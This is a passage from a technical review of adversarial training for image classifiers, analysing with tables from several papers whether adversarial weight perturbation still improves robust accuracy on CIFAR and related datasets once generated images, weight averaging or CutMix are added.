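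Each batch mixes original and generated images in a fixed proportion, which Wang and colleagues call the original-to-generated ratio. A ratio of 0.3 means that 30% of the batch is original, although the name suggests three original images for every ten generated ones. They use 0.3 with 1 million generated images and 0.2 with more.

Robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the generated images. It was 57.78% with EDM images made in 5 sampling steps and 63.35% with images made in 20 steps.

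### Why an epoch costs the same

In these recipes, an epoch is a fixed number of images rather than a complete pass through the data. Wang and colleagues set it at 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, however many generated images are available. At a ratio of 0.3, each epoch uses 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. With a batch size of 512, a 400-epoch run takes about 39,000 steps whether the pool holds 100,000 images or 50 million. Each step attacks the same number of images, so it takes the same amount of computation. Generating the images takes additional computation.

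Gowal and colleagues also count epochs this way, calling them "CIFAR-10-equivalent" epochs. Researchers can therefore compare runs with and without added data by matching their epochs and batch size.

This definition also changes how often the network trains on each image. Over 400 epochs at a ratio of 0.3, it trains on each original image about 120 times on average, compared with 400 times without generated data. The run draws 14 million generated samples in total, so it uses each image in a pool of 1 million about 14 times. It never uses most of the images in a pool of 50 million.

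### How many images stop the late decline

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the generated-image pool and kept the rest of the run nearly constant. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on held-out images. They then measured the robust accuracy of the best and last checkpoints with AutoAttack. The last column below is the average number of times the run uses each generated image, calculated from their batch mix.

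| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Change | Uses per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 | 14 |
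| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0 | about 3 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 | under 1 |

The network lost 9.08 points between its best and last checkpoints without generated images, and 0.80 points with 200,000 of them. With 500,000 or more, the change was about zero. Five repeated runs at 1 million images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the small changes at these larger sizes are probably noise. All of these runs used weight averaging, and Wang and colleagues do not list AWP among their settings.

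Adding 1 million generated images also raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by about nine points. That checkpoint moved from epoch 91 to the end of the run because the network could keep learning at low learning rates without losing test robustness. Its clean accuracy rose from 84.55% to 91.13%, whereas AWP lowered clean accuracy in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 runs at the 8/255 limit.

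Wang and colleagues see no significant improvement beyond 500,000 generated images, but robust accuracy at the best checkpoint still rose by 1.8 points between 500,000 and 50 million, about as much as AWP adds in some settings. They attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity. A simpler explanation for part of it is the number of training steps. A 400-epoch run draws at most about 16 million generated images, so it can't benefit much from a larger pool.

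Their experiment on training length supports this second explanation. With 20 million generated images and a batch size of 2,048, the last checkpoint reached 63.84% after 400 epochs, 65.63% after 800, 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. The same WRN-28-10 could therefore gain about 3.5 points more than it did in 400 epochs. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

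The 2,400-epoch run also suggests that repeating the original images doesn't cause robust overfitting as long as most of each batch is relatively new to the network. By the end of that run, the network had seen each original image about 480 times, more than in the 400-epoch run without generated data, and robust accuracy still had not declined.

AWP adds 17% to the computation of a TRADES run, and these figures allow a rough estimate of what the same computation would gain if used for longer training. If robust accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of epochs between the measured lengths, training 17% longer would add about 0.4 points at 400 epochs and under 0.1 at 1,600. In a 400-epoch run, AWP therefore has to add more than about 0.4 points to be the better use of the extra computation.

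### Splitting the AWP gain in two

Part of what AWP does on the original data is to prevent the late decline, and added data does that too. The results of Wu and colleagues for the best and last checkpoints make it possible to estimate how large this part is. By definition,

$$\text{gain}_{\text{last}}=\text{gain}_{\text{best}}+\big(\text{decline without AWP}-\text{decline with AWP}\big)$$

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell by 8.35 points from the best checkpoint to the last without AWP, and by 0.66 points with it. AWP raised robust accuracy by 2.60 points at the best checkpoint and by 10.29 at the last, and the 7.69-point difference between these gains is the decline that AWP prevented.

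Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison on SVHN and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They also tried an L2 limit of 128/255, which caps the overall length of the change to an image instead of the change to each color value. All figures are averages over five runs with a PreAct ResNet-18, tested against 20-step PGD attacks.

| Dataset and limit | AWP gain, best checkpoint | AWP gain, last checkpoint | Part due to prevented decline |
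|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | +2.60 | +10.29 | 7.69 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | +3.49 | +9.46 | 5.97 |
| SVHN, L-infinity | +5.76 | +11.38 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | +3.54 | +6.15 | 2.61 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | +4.27 | +9.39 | 5.12 |
| SVHN, L2 | +5.70 | +2.70 | −3.00 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the L-infinity limit, 75% and 63% of AWP's gain at the last checkpoint comes from preventing a decline in robust accuracy. The share is closer to half in the other settings, except on SVHN with the L2 limit, where it is negative because the network trained with AWP declined more than the one without. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, argue that AWP reduces robust overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, so early stopping is still necessary. This is clearly true on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 early stopping adds less than a point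 with AWP.

Weight perturbation is unlikely to produce the larger gains measured at the last checkpoint if training already stops early or uses 500,000 added images. The gain at the best checkpoint may remain. For a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, that gain in accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.44 percentage points for plain adversarial training, 3.09 for TRADES and 3.13 for MART.

### Why the remaining gain might also vanish

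The split is less clear than the table suggests, because preventing overfitting can also raise robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. Early stopping ends training while robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. A method that delays overfitting lets the network keep fitting the training data through the low-learning-rate epochs, so its robust test accuracy can peak later and higher. Added data has the same effect on a larger scale, moving the best epoch from 91 to 395. If AWP's gain at the best checkpoint comes mostly from delaying overfitting, added data will replace that gain too.

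The loss around the weights gives a second reason to expect overlap. The RST model of Wu and colleagues already had a flatter loss landscape than plain adversarial training, but they judged this from plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it. For a classifier with weights $w$, their average-case measure is the rise in adversarial loss when random noise $\nu$ moves the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)$$

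They average this over test images and limit the noise in each layer to a fraction of that layer's norm, as AWP does. Measures without such a relative limit can be misleading. For example, rescaling the weights of one network changed the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the rescaling. A worst-case version of the measure replaces the average over $\nu$ with a maximum, which is close to what AWP searches for during training.

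In these experiments, flatness fell sharply during robust overfitting. Training with additional unlabeled images and training with AWP both gave flatter minima than plain adversarial training, and the additional images generally gave the highest robustness of the methods compared. But a correlation across models can't show whether the two effects add up. In the plots, AWP's loss landscape also looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones, which AWP is supposed to flatten. Across all the models, average-case flatness tracked robustness better than worst-case flatness did.

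The third reason is underfitting. Test robustness equals training robustness minus the gap between them, and AWP lowers both training robustness and the gap. Without generated images, the gap in the runs of Wang and colleagues was nearly 60 points at the last epoch, so even a modest proportional reduction amounted to many points. As they added images, robust accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set. This left AWP a smaller gap to reduce for the same loss of training robustness. Wu and colleagues give the same caveat about their own method, that a flatter loss landscape helps test robustness only if training robustness is high.

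It is debatable how much network capacity limits a data-rich run. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues found that 5 million generated images raised a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%, but a smaller ResNet-50 only from 42.57% to 42.75%. This fits the idea that a small network can't use the extra images. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where going from a WRN-28-10 to the much larger WRN-70-16 added 2.70 points without generated images, 2.85 with 1 million and 2.72 with 100 million. If generated images had made capacity the main limit, the larger network should have gained more from them. Together with the gains from longer training, this suggests that many data-rich CIFAR-10 runs stop before they use the network's full capacity. AWP could still hurt such a run by slowing its fit to the training images.

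### Why AWP might still help

AWP raises peak test robustness. Weight penalties, cutout and mixup did not do so in an earlier comparison, or when Wu and colleagues repeated it. Overfitting has barely begun at the peak. In the schedules they examined, the gap between training and test robustness was at most about 10 points before test robustness began to decline. So AWP probably does more than delay the decline, although the longer period of useful training may account for some of the gain.

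Added data also leaves a gap that more samples can't close, because generated images differ from real ones. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on 1 million DDPM images and no originals. It reached 58.43% on the CIFAR-10 test set, 5.74 points less than on unseen images from the same generator. With images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, the difference was 51.61 points. The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss surface on test images is a slightly shifted copy of the surface on training images, so weights in a flat region lose little from the shift. This argument doesn't require the shift to come from having too few images. It could equally come from the difference between generated and real photographs, in which case AWP would help even with an unlimited pool of generated images. However, nobody has established that flatness protects against this kind of shift.

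The case for AWP is stronger with smaller pools of generated images. With 100,000 generated images, the network still lost 5.43 points by the end of training, and with 50,000 it lost 6.86, so AWP has a decline to prevent in both runs. When only a few images can be added per original, the gain from AWP should be closer to its gain on the original data, at least at the last checkpoint.

The two views lead to different predictions for large pools. If AWP and added data have the same effect, the AWP gain at the best checkpoint should shrink toward zero as the pool grows, and it could turn negative for small networks and short runs. Wu and colleagues got only about half a point from AWP on top of RST, which somewhat favors this view. If the two are complementary, a gain of one to three points should survive in runs where the network fits its training images well. Such runs use large networks and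 many epochs, so a 400-epoch test on a WRN-28-10 could miss the effect.

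## What studies found when they combined weight perturbation with added data

Choosing between these two predictions requires two runs with the same added data that differ only in AWP. Wu and colleagues made two approximate comparisons of this kind in 2020. On CIFAR-10, AWP added 0.52 points with RST and 2.47 points with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Two later papers use both AWP and generated images, but neither compares runs on generated images with and without AWP. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), Kanai and colleagues add AWP to some runs and a million generated images to others, but never both to the same run. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), all the runs with generated images appear to include AWP.

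| Work | Added data | Network | Gamma | AWP gain with added data | Change from original data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, RST | 500,000 external images | WRN-28-10 | 0.005 | +0.52 | Shrank |
| Wu and colleagues, pre-training | ImageNet, before fine-tuning | WRN-28-10 | 0.005 | +2.47 | Persisted |
| *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* | 1 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | – | No run with AWP | Cannot tell |
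| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* | 1 million DDPM images | ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 | 0.005 | No run without AWP | Cannot tell |

None of these results shows AWP lowering robust accuracy in a run with added data. But AWP's gain shrank in the setting closest to current practice, where added images make up much of every batch.

### Five comparisons from 2020

Wu and colleagues tested AWP with five training methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Two of these, RST and pre-training, use added data, while plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART use only the original images.

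| Method | Network | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | Robust, without AWP | Robust, with AWP | AWP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% | +1.44 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% | +3.09 |
| MART | WRN-34-10 | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% | +3.13 |
| Pre-training | WRN-28-10 | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% | +2.47 |
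| RST | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% | +0.52 |

RST trains with the TRADES loss, so TRADES is the natural comparison. The AWP gain with RST is about a sixth of the gain with TRADES. This is only partly because the RST model is better and has fewer errors to fix. AWP also removed a smaller share of the errors made under attack, 1.3% for the RST model compared with 6.6% for the TRADES model.

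The smaller network alone can't explain this, because the pre-training runs use the same WRN-28-10 and their gain is nearly as large as the gain with TRADES.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) introduced a pre-training method in which the network first trains on ImageNet, then continues on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate. Wu and colleagues ran this second stage, called fine-tuning, for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The ImageNet images therefore affect only the starting weights for fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the network sees the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images repeatedly, which is the setting where AWP is known to help. In RST, by contrast, external images are present throughout training, so the network repeats each image less often.

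This fits the idea that AWP and added data overlap when both act during the same stage of training. But there is only one comparison of each kind, and the two methods also differ in training images, training length and learning rate.

### Where the baselines came from

Wu and colleagues apparently did not train both models in each pair themselves for the AutoAttack figures, which makes the comparison less clean. They say they compared AWP with the "leaderboard results" of the other methods, meaning the scores that AutoAttack's maintainers published for models released by other teams. According to a footnote, the exception is plain adversarial training, where the leaderboard model was a WRN-34-20 and they give a WRN-34-10 result instead. The other four baselines are therefore probably scores of released models.

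Clean accuracy can partly check whether the baselines are the published models. Carmon and colleagues reported 89.7% for their RST model, and the RST baseline has 89.69%, which suggests that they are the same model. The published TRADES model has 84.9%, but the TRADES baseline has 84.65%, so that row may combine the clean accuracy of one model with the AutoAttack score of another.

If the RST baseline is the released model, AWP is not the only difference between it and the AWP run. Wu and colleagues say that Carmon and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule, but they describe their own runs as cutting the rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. This difference could favor either model. Wu and colleagues also report the highest robustness that any checkpoint reached against each attack, which inflates the AWP result because a released model has only one checkpoint to score. The true gain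 from adding AWP to RST may therefore be below 0.52 points.

The gain is also small, at 52 of the 10,000 test images. Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.40 points over five runs for each result, but a spread can't be calculated from a single released model. The safest reading of the RST result is that AWP added between zero and one point.

### The gain depends on the attack

Wu and colleagues also tested each model with weaker attacks. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes the image in one step of the full allowed size. CW is PGD with a loss that compares class scores directly, and SPSA estimates gradients by querying the model.

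| Test | AWP effect with TRADES | AWP effect with pre-training | AWP effect with RST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | +0.71 | +0.44 | −1.44 |
| FGSM | +2.17 | +3.07 | −1.66 |
| PGD, 20 steps | +2.94 | +4.03 | +1.13 |
| PGD, 100 steps | +3.05 | +4.41 | +1.36 |
| CW | +2.87 | +3.33 | +1.15 |
| SPSA | +2.75 | +3.00 | +1.12 |
| AutoAttack | +3.09 | +2.47 | +0.52 |

Adding weight perturbation to TRADES raises robust accuracy by close to three points against every attack except FGSM. With RST, the gain is a bit over one point against the iterative attacks but half that against AutoAttack, so testing only with 20-step PGD would have doubled the reported gain. With pre-training, the gain drops similarly, from 4.03 points against 20-step PGD to 2.47 against AutoAttack.

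There are two possible reasons why the gains differ between PGD and AutoAttack. AWP may make a model somewhat harder for PGD to attack without making it equally more robust. Or the AutoAttack baselines may come from different models than the PGD baselines, so the columns aren't comparable. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but either is a reason to discount gains under PGD in data-rich runs.

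RST is also the only method with which AWP lowered accuracy under FGSM. FGSM is a weak, single-step attack, so accuracy under it partly follows clean accuracy, which fell by 1.44 points. With RST, AWP lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points for each point of robust accuracy it added. The sum of clean and robust accuracy is a crude measure of the overall trade-off. AWP raised this sum by 3.80 points with TRADES, 3.39 with MART, 2.91 with pre-training and 0.94 with plain adversarial training, but lowered it by 0.92 with RST.

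Raising the weight beta in the TRADES loss makes a similar trade without AWP and needs no extra computation. To show that AWP is worth its extra computation in an RST run, a researcher would have to compare it with a baseline whose beta was also tuned, ideally at equal clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues took the baseline settings from the original papers, so their RST comparison doesn't show whether it is.

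### Measuring the overlap

Four scores are enough to measure how much AWP and added data overlap. Let $R_{00}$ be robust accuracy with neither, $R_{10}$ with AWP only, $R_{01}$ with added data only and $R_{11}$ with both. The overlap is the change in the AWP gain once the data is there, and it equals the change in the data's gain once AWP is there:

$$\big(R_{11}-R_{01}\big)-\big(R_{10}-R_{00}\big)=\big(R_{11}-R_{10}\big)-\big(R_{01}-R_{00}\big)$$

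In the TRADES and RST rows, the external images added 6.45 points without AWP and 3.88 with it. AWP added 3.09 points without the external images and 0.52 with them. Each gain was therefore 2.57 points smaller when the two were combined. If the gains had simply added up, RST with AWP would have reached 62.62% instead of 60.05%.

The RST network is smaller than the TRADES network, so both data gains are probably a little too low. These errors cancel out in the overlap if AWP helps the two networks equally. The overlap is also uncertain because the baselines are, so its sign and rough size matter more than its exact value.

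Added data alone scored 59.53% and AWP alone scored 56.17%, even though the network trained with added data was smaller. AWP takes much less work than collecting and labeling half a million images, but it doesn't replace them.

### A new loss, with AWP or with generated images

In a study that was not about AWP, Kanai and colleagues investigated why methods that focus training on difficult images do well against PGD but poorly against AutoAttack. Their explanation was that these methods give easy images less weight in the loss, which shrinks the margins of easy images without increasing those of difficult ones. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

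They replaced the cross-entropy loss for difficult images with a one-vs-the-rest loss. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the true class, the two losses are

$$\mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k},\qquad \mathrm{OVR}=-z_y+\sum_k\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

For an example with three classes, scores of $(2,1,0)$ and the first class correct, the cross-entropy is 0.41 and the one-vs-the-rest loss is 2.13. A gradient step on the scores widens the margin at a rate of 0.58 with cross-entropy and 0.85 with the one-vs-the-rest loss. Kanai and colleagues prove that in a simplified problem, the margin under the one-vs-the-rest loss eventually grows to twice the margin under cross-entropy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio between the margins was 1.87 at the last epoch.

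Their method, SOVR ("switching one-vs-the-rest"), applies the new loss to the fixed share of images in each batch with the smallest margins and cross-entropy to the rest. A variant called TSOVR replaces the cross-entropy term in TRADES with this mixture.

Kanai and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 models three times and averaged the robust accuracy. The first two columns below show results for a WRN-34-10 trained on the original data, and the last shows results for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million DDPM-generated images.

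| Loss | Original data | Original data with AWP | AWP gain | DDPM images, no AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.9% | 55.0% | +3.1 | 59.3% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 55.6% | +2.7 | 60.1% |
| SOVR | 53.1% | 56.0% | +2.9 | 60.9% |
| TSOVR | 53.3% | 56.4% | +3.1 | 60.9% |

These results confirm that AWP adds about three points on the original data, at least without weight averaging, and the gain hardly depends on the loss. The TRADES runs with and without AWP are the most closely matched, since Kanai and colleagues followed the settings of Wu and colleagues for both. For cross-entropy, they ran AWP in the TRADES-AWP setup, with its warm-up and unstandardized images, while their baseline used standardized images. That difference may explain part of the 3.1-point gain, which is more than double the 1.44 points that Wu and colleagues reported.

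Tuning also differed. Kanai and colleagues searched a grid of settings for the new loss in the runs with AWP, but tuned the WRN-34-10 without AWP only coarsely because of the computation involved. Extra tuning tends to help the method that gets it, so the SOVR and TSOVR gains may be slightly too large.

Kanai and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the published AWP results, even with the original, unmodified code. They suggest this is because they report averages. For TRADES with AWP, they got 55.6% against the published 56.17%. That difference is small, but it is larger than the entire gain from adding AWP to RST.

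No run combines AWP with the DDPM images, so this paper doesn't show how much of AWP's three-point gain would remain with them. Adding the two gains for TRADES would give about 62.8%, while a gain of only half a point from AWP, as with RST, would give about 60.6%. A paired test on this setup should be able to distinguish these outcomes, because TRADES with generated images has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs.

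The new loss contrasts with AWP in that it kept its gain both when combined with AWP and when trained with DDPM images. SOVR scored 1.2 points higher than cross-entropy on the original data, 1.0 higher with AWP and 1.6 higher with the DDPM images. TSOVR scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 points higher than TRADES in the same three settings. These gains are small, and the cross-entropy results with DDPM images varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

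Kanai and colleagues explain that SOVR mainly reduces robust errors on the training images, so it counters underfitting more than overfitting. AWP and added data both narrow the gap between training and test robustness. It makes sense that a method that improves the fit would add to the benefit of either one, while two methods that narrow the gap would interfere with each other. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people training with many generated images should first consider changes that improve the fit.

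### Difficult images and memorization

Giving more weight to difficult images helps only up to a point. Kanai and colleagues found that robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 was highest when the new loss covered 40% of each batch. Covering more of the batch kept increasing the margins on the training images but also widened the gap between training and test robustness.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that in adversarial training a network fits the hardest images only by memorizing them. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often models got them wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised accuracy on adversarial test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered accuracy on adversarial test images to 49.71%.

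Another of their tests shows the memorization directly. They adversarially trained one model on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest, and then attacked both models on those 5,000. The first model reached up to 100% accuracy on them, while the second got 0%. A model trained without the 5,000 easiest images still got many of those right.

After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, accuracy under attack began to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test images, which matches the timing of robust overfitting. Accuracy on the easy training images stayed about the same.

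Memorization would help explain why AWP helps less when training data is plentiful. With only the original data, the 10,000 hardest images make up 20% of the average batch. If 70% of each batch is generated, they make up only 6%, and the network trains on each of them less often. Generated images may also be easier on average, particularly when the trainer keeps only the samples that a standard classifier scores highest, as Wang and colleagues did for their set of 1 million. The network may then memorize less, which would leave less memorization for AWP to prevent. This explanation is speculative, since memorization of hard images is only one proposed cause of robust overfitting.

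Judging by the settings that Kanai and colleagues chose for TSOVR, AWP and added data each apparently let the network fit its training images more closely before overfitting became a problem. Without either, the best settings for the WRN-34-10 applied the new loss to 20% of each batch with a weight of 0.8. With AWP, they applied it to every image with a weight of 1.2, and with the DDPM images to every image with a weight of 1.6. The settings for SOVR don't show the same pattern, as its weight fell from 0.4 to 0.2 with the DDPM images.

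### AWP on top of weight averaging

Most recipes with generated images already use weight averaging, so the relevant question is what AWP adds to it. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* reports the most evidence on this, though nearly all of it is on original data.

The paper's method, ADR, trains the network on softened labels. An ordinary label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. ADR takes the predictions of the weight-averaged model, softens them, and mixes them with the ordinary label:

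1. Divide the averaged model's scores by a temperature above or equal to 1 and convert them to probabilities $q$. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.
2. Start from a mixing share $s$, which rises during training. If the averaged model prefers a wrong class, reduce the share by the difference between that class's probability and the true class's. Call the result $s_i$, limited to values between 0 and 1.
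3. Use $s_i\,q+(1-s_i)\,y$ as the label, where $y$ is the ordinary label.

For example, the averaged model might give a photograph of a dog the probabilities 0.3 for dog, 0.5 for cat and 0.2 for deer, with $s=0.8$. It rates cat 0.2 higher than dog, so the share of its prediction in the new label falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The new label is 0.58 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.12 for deer. Dog now has the highest probability, but the network also learns that this photograph looks somewhat like a cat.

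ADR already computes a running average of the weights (WA), so testing WA takes no extra training. The experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet-200, which has 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes. All of them use a gamma of 0.005 and a checkpoint selected on held-out images. The table gives the gain in robust accuracy from adding AWP to a model with WA, and to a model with both WA and ADR.

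| Dataset | Network | Loss | AWP gain over WA | AWP gain over WA and ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | +0.79 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | cross-entropy | +1.04 | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | +1.09 | +0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | cross-entropy | +0.51 | +1.14 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | WRN-34-10 | cross-entropy | +0.45 | +0.32 |
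| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | TRADES | +0.15 | −0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | TRADES | +0.93 | +0.52 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | TRADES | −0.03 | +0.31 |

The average of these 18 gains is 0.51 points, almost exactly the gain that Wu and colleagues got with RST. Three of the 18 are negative, though two are too small to mean much. None of the runs used added data, so WA alone apparently removes most of the three-point gain that AWP gives in recipes without WA.

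For a WRN-34-10 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the ADR experiments reached 52.12% with plain adversarial training, 53.97% with WA, and 55.01% with both WA and AWP. Kanai and colleagues reached 55.0% with AWP and without WA. The two papers use different code and different values of gamma, so the match may be partly luck. If it holds, WA adds little to a model that already has AWP, and AWP adds only about a point to a model that already has WA.

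The effect on clean accuracy is less predictable. On CIFAR-10, adding AWP to WA raised clean accuracy from 83.48% to 87.42% on the WRN-34-10 but lowered it from 83.71% to 82.91% on the ResNet-18. Kanai and colleagues also found that AWP raised clean accuracy on a WRN-34-10 trained with cross-entropy, from 85.6% to 87.8%, while Wu and colleagues found a slight fall for the same combination. AWP sometimes raises both clean and robust accuracy, so the 1.44-point drop in clean accuracy with RST can't be an unavoidable effect of the method.

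Larger networks seem to benefit more from AWP. With cross-entropy, the average gain is 0.77 points over the six WRN-34-10 comparisons and 0.56 over the six ResNet-18 comparisons. The trend is weak, but it is consistent with the argument that a network needs spare capacity to benefit from AWP.

Wu and colleagues don't list weight averaging (WA) among their settings, so in their RST run only the external images could have reduced the gain from AWP. In a current recipe, both WA and added data can reduce it. Little or nothing is left if they remove separate parts of the gain, but about half a point could remain if they remove the same part. The published runs aren't enough to tell which is the case.

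### The ADR runs with generated images

The ADR experiments with added data use CIFAR-100 and a million DDPM images, which make up 75% of each batch. A PreAct ResNet-18 reached 29.59% robust accuracy and a WRN-34-10 reached 32.19%. The best runs without added data reached 28.50% and 31.60%, which is 1.09 and 0.59 points lower. Those runs combine ADR, WA and AWP. The runs with generated images very likely include AWP too, because the paper carries its other settings over to them, but it gives no results with generated images and without AWP.

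Of the four scores that the overlap calculation needs, only $R_{01}$ is missing. It's possible to work out what it would have to be for AWP to have helped. Taking the runs with WA and ADR as the starting point:

| Network | Neither ($R_{00}$) | AWP only ($R_{10}$) | Both ($R_{11}$) | Data gain without AWP at which the AWP gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27.51% | 28.50% | 29.59% | 2.08 |
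| WRN-34-10 | 30.46% | 31.60% | 32.19% | 1.73 |

AWP lowered a model's robust accuracy in the final runs if the generated images would have added more than 2.08 points to the ResNet-18, or more than 1.73 to the WRN-34-10, without AWP, and raised it if they would have added less. On CIFAR-10, a million generated images usually add six points or more without AWP. CIFAR-100 is harder and gains there are smaller, so this doesn't settle the question, but a gain above two points from the data is plausible.

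The runs with and without generated images also differ in other ways. Those with generated images last for 400 epochs at a batch size of 1,024, compared with 200 epochs at 128 for the others. They also replace ReLU with SiLU, a smoother activation function, and raise and then lower the learning rate in a single cycle. Some of the 1.09- and 0.59-point gains may come from these differences instead of the images. If so, the images added even less to models that already had AWP, WA and ADR.

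The paper's comparison with earlier work also points to overlap. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with ADR, WA and AWP and no added data reached 28.50%, the same result Rebuffi and colleagues had reached with a similar network and a million DDPM images. The ADR run that combines all three methods with the images is only 1.09 points better.

Comparisons between teams can't isolate the effect of AWP, however. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) use helper-based adversarial training, which adds auxiliary "helper" images during training. With a million DDPM images, their ResNet-18 has 28.88% robust accuracy and 61.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The ADR model has 0.71 points more robust accuracy and 3.62 points less clean accuracy. The two recipes differ in their labels and auxiliary images, and probably in their use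 of AWP, so neither difference can be attributed to any one of these.

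## How other regularizers behave with added data and with weight perturbation

The evidence on AWP with added data consists of two approximate comparisons from 2020. There is better evidence on other regularizers (changes to training that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely). Researchers have trained some of them with and without added data under matched settings, and a few papers combine them with weight perturbation. These results don't replace a direct test of AWP, but they give a rough idea of how added data affects a gain of about three points.

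### CutMix with and without added data

CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one training image, pastes it over another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image occupies. If a patch from a cat photograph covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the label becomes 75% dog and 25% cat. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) compares CutMix with the usual augmentation, which pads each image by a few pixels and takes a random crop. All runs in this comparison use the TRADES loss and weight averaging (WA), without AWP.

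On CIFAR-10 with only the original images, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%. With 500,000 external images added, it lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%. CutMix raised the robust accuracy of the much larger WRN-70-16 in both cases, from 57.17% to 60.07% on the original data but only from 65.88% to 66.56% with the external images.

Rebuffi and colleagues expected this pattern. In their view, extra images are generally more useful than altered copies of the originals, and a WRN-28-10 has too little capacity to benefit fully from both. The WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters instead of 36 million, so it has some capacity left to learn from CutMix too. Their measurements of image similarity support the claim that extra images are more useful. In the feature space they used, the nearest neighbor of a CutMix image was a training image 84% of the time.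 For the external images, the nearest neighbor was a training image 30% of the time and a test image 29% of the time, so these images add variety that the training set lacks.

They also tested CutMix with a million DDPM-generated images, on more datasets and under the L2 limit of 128/255. The table lists every setting where their scores allow a comparison.

| Dataset and limit | Added data | Network | Gain from the data alone | CutMix gain without the data | CutMix gain with the data |
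|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 500,000 external | WRN-28-10 | +8.61 | +3.06 | −0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 500,000 external | WRN-70-16 | +8.71 | +2.90 | +0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 1 million DDPM | WRN-28-10 | +6.29 | +3.06 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 1 million DDPM | WRN-70-16 | +6.41 | +2.90 | +0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1 million DDPM | WRN-28-10 | +4.81 | +3.56 | +1.32 |
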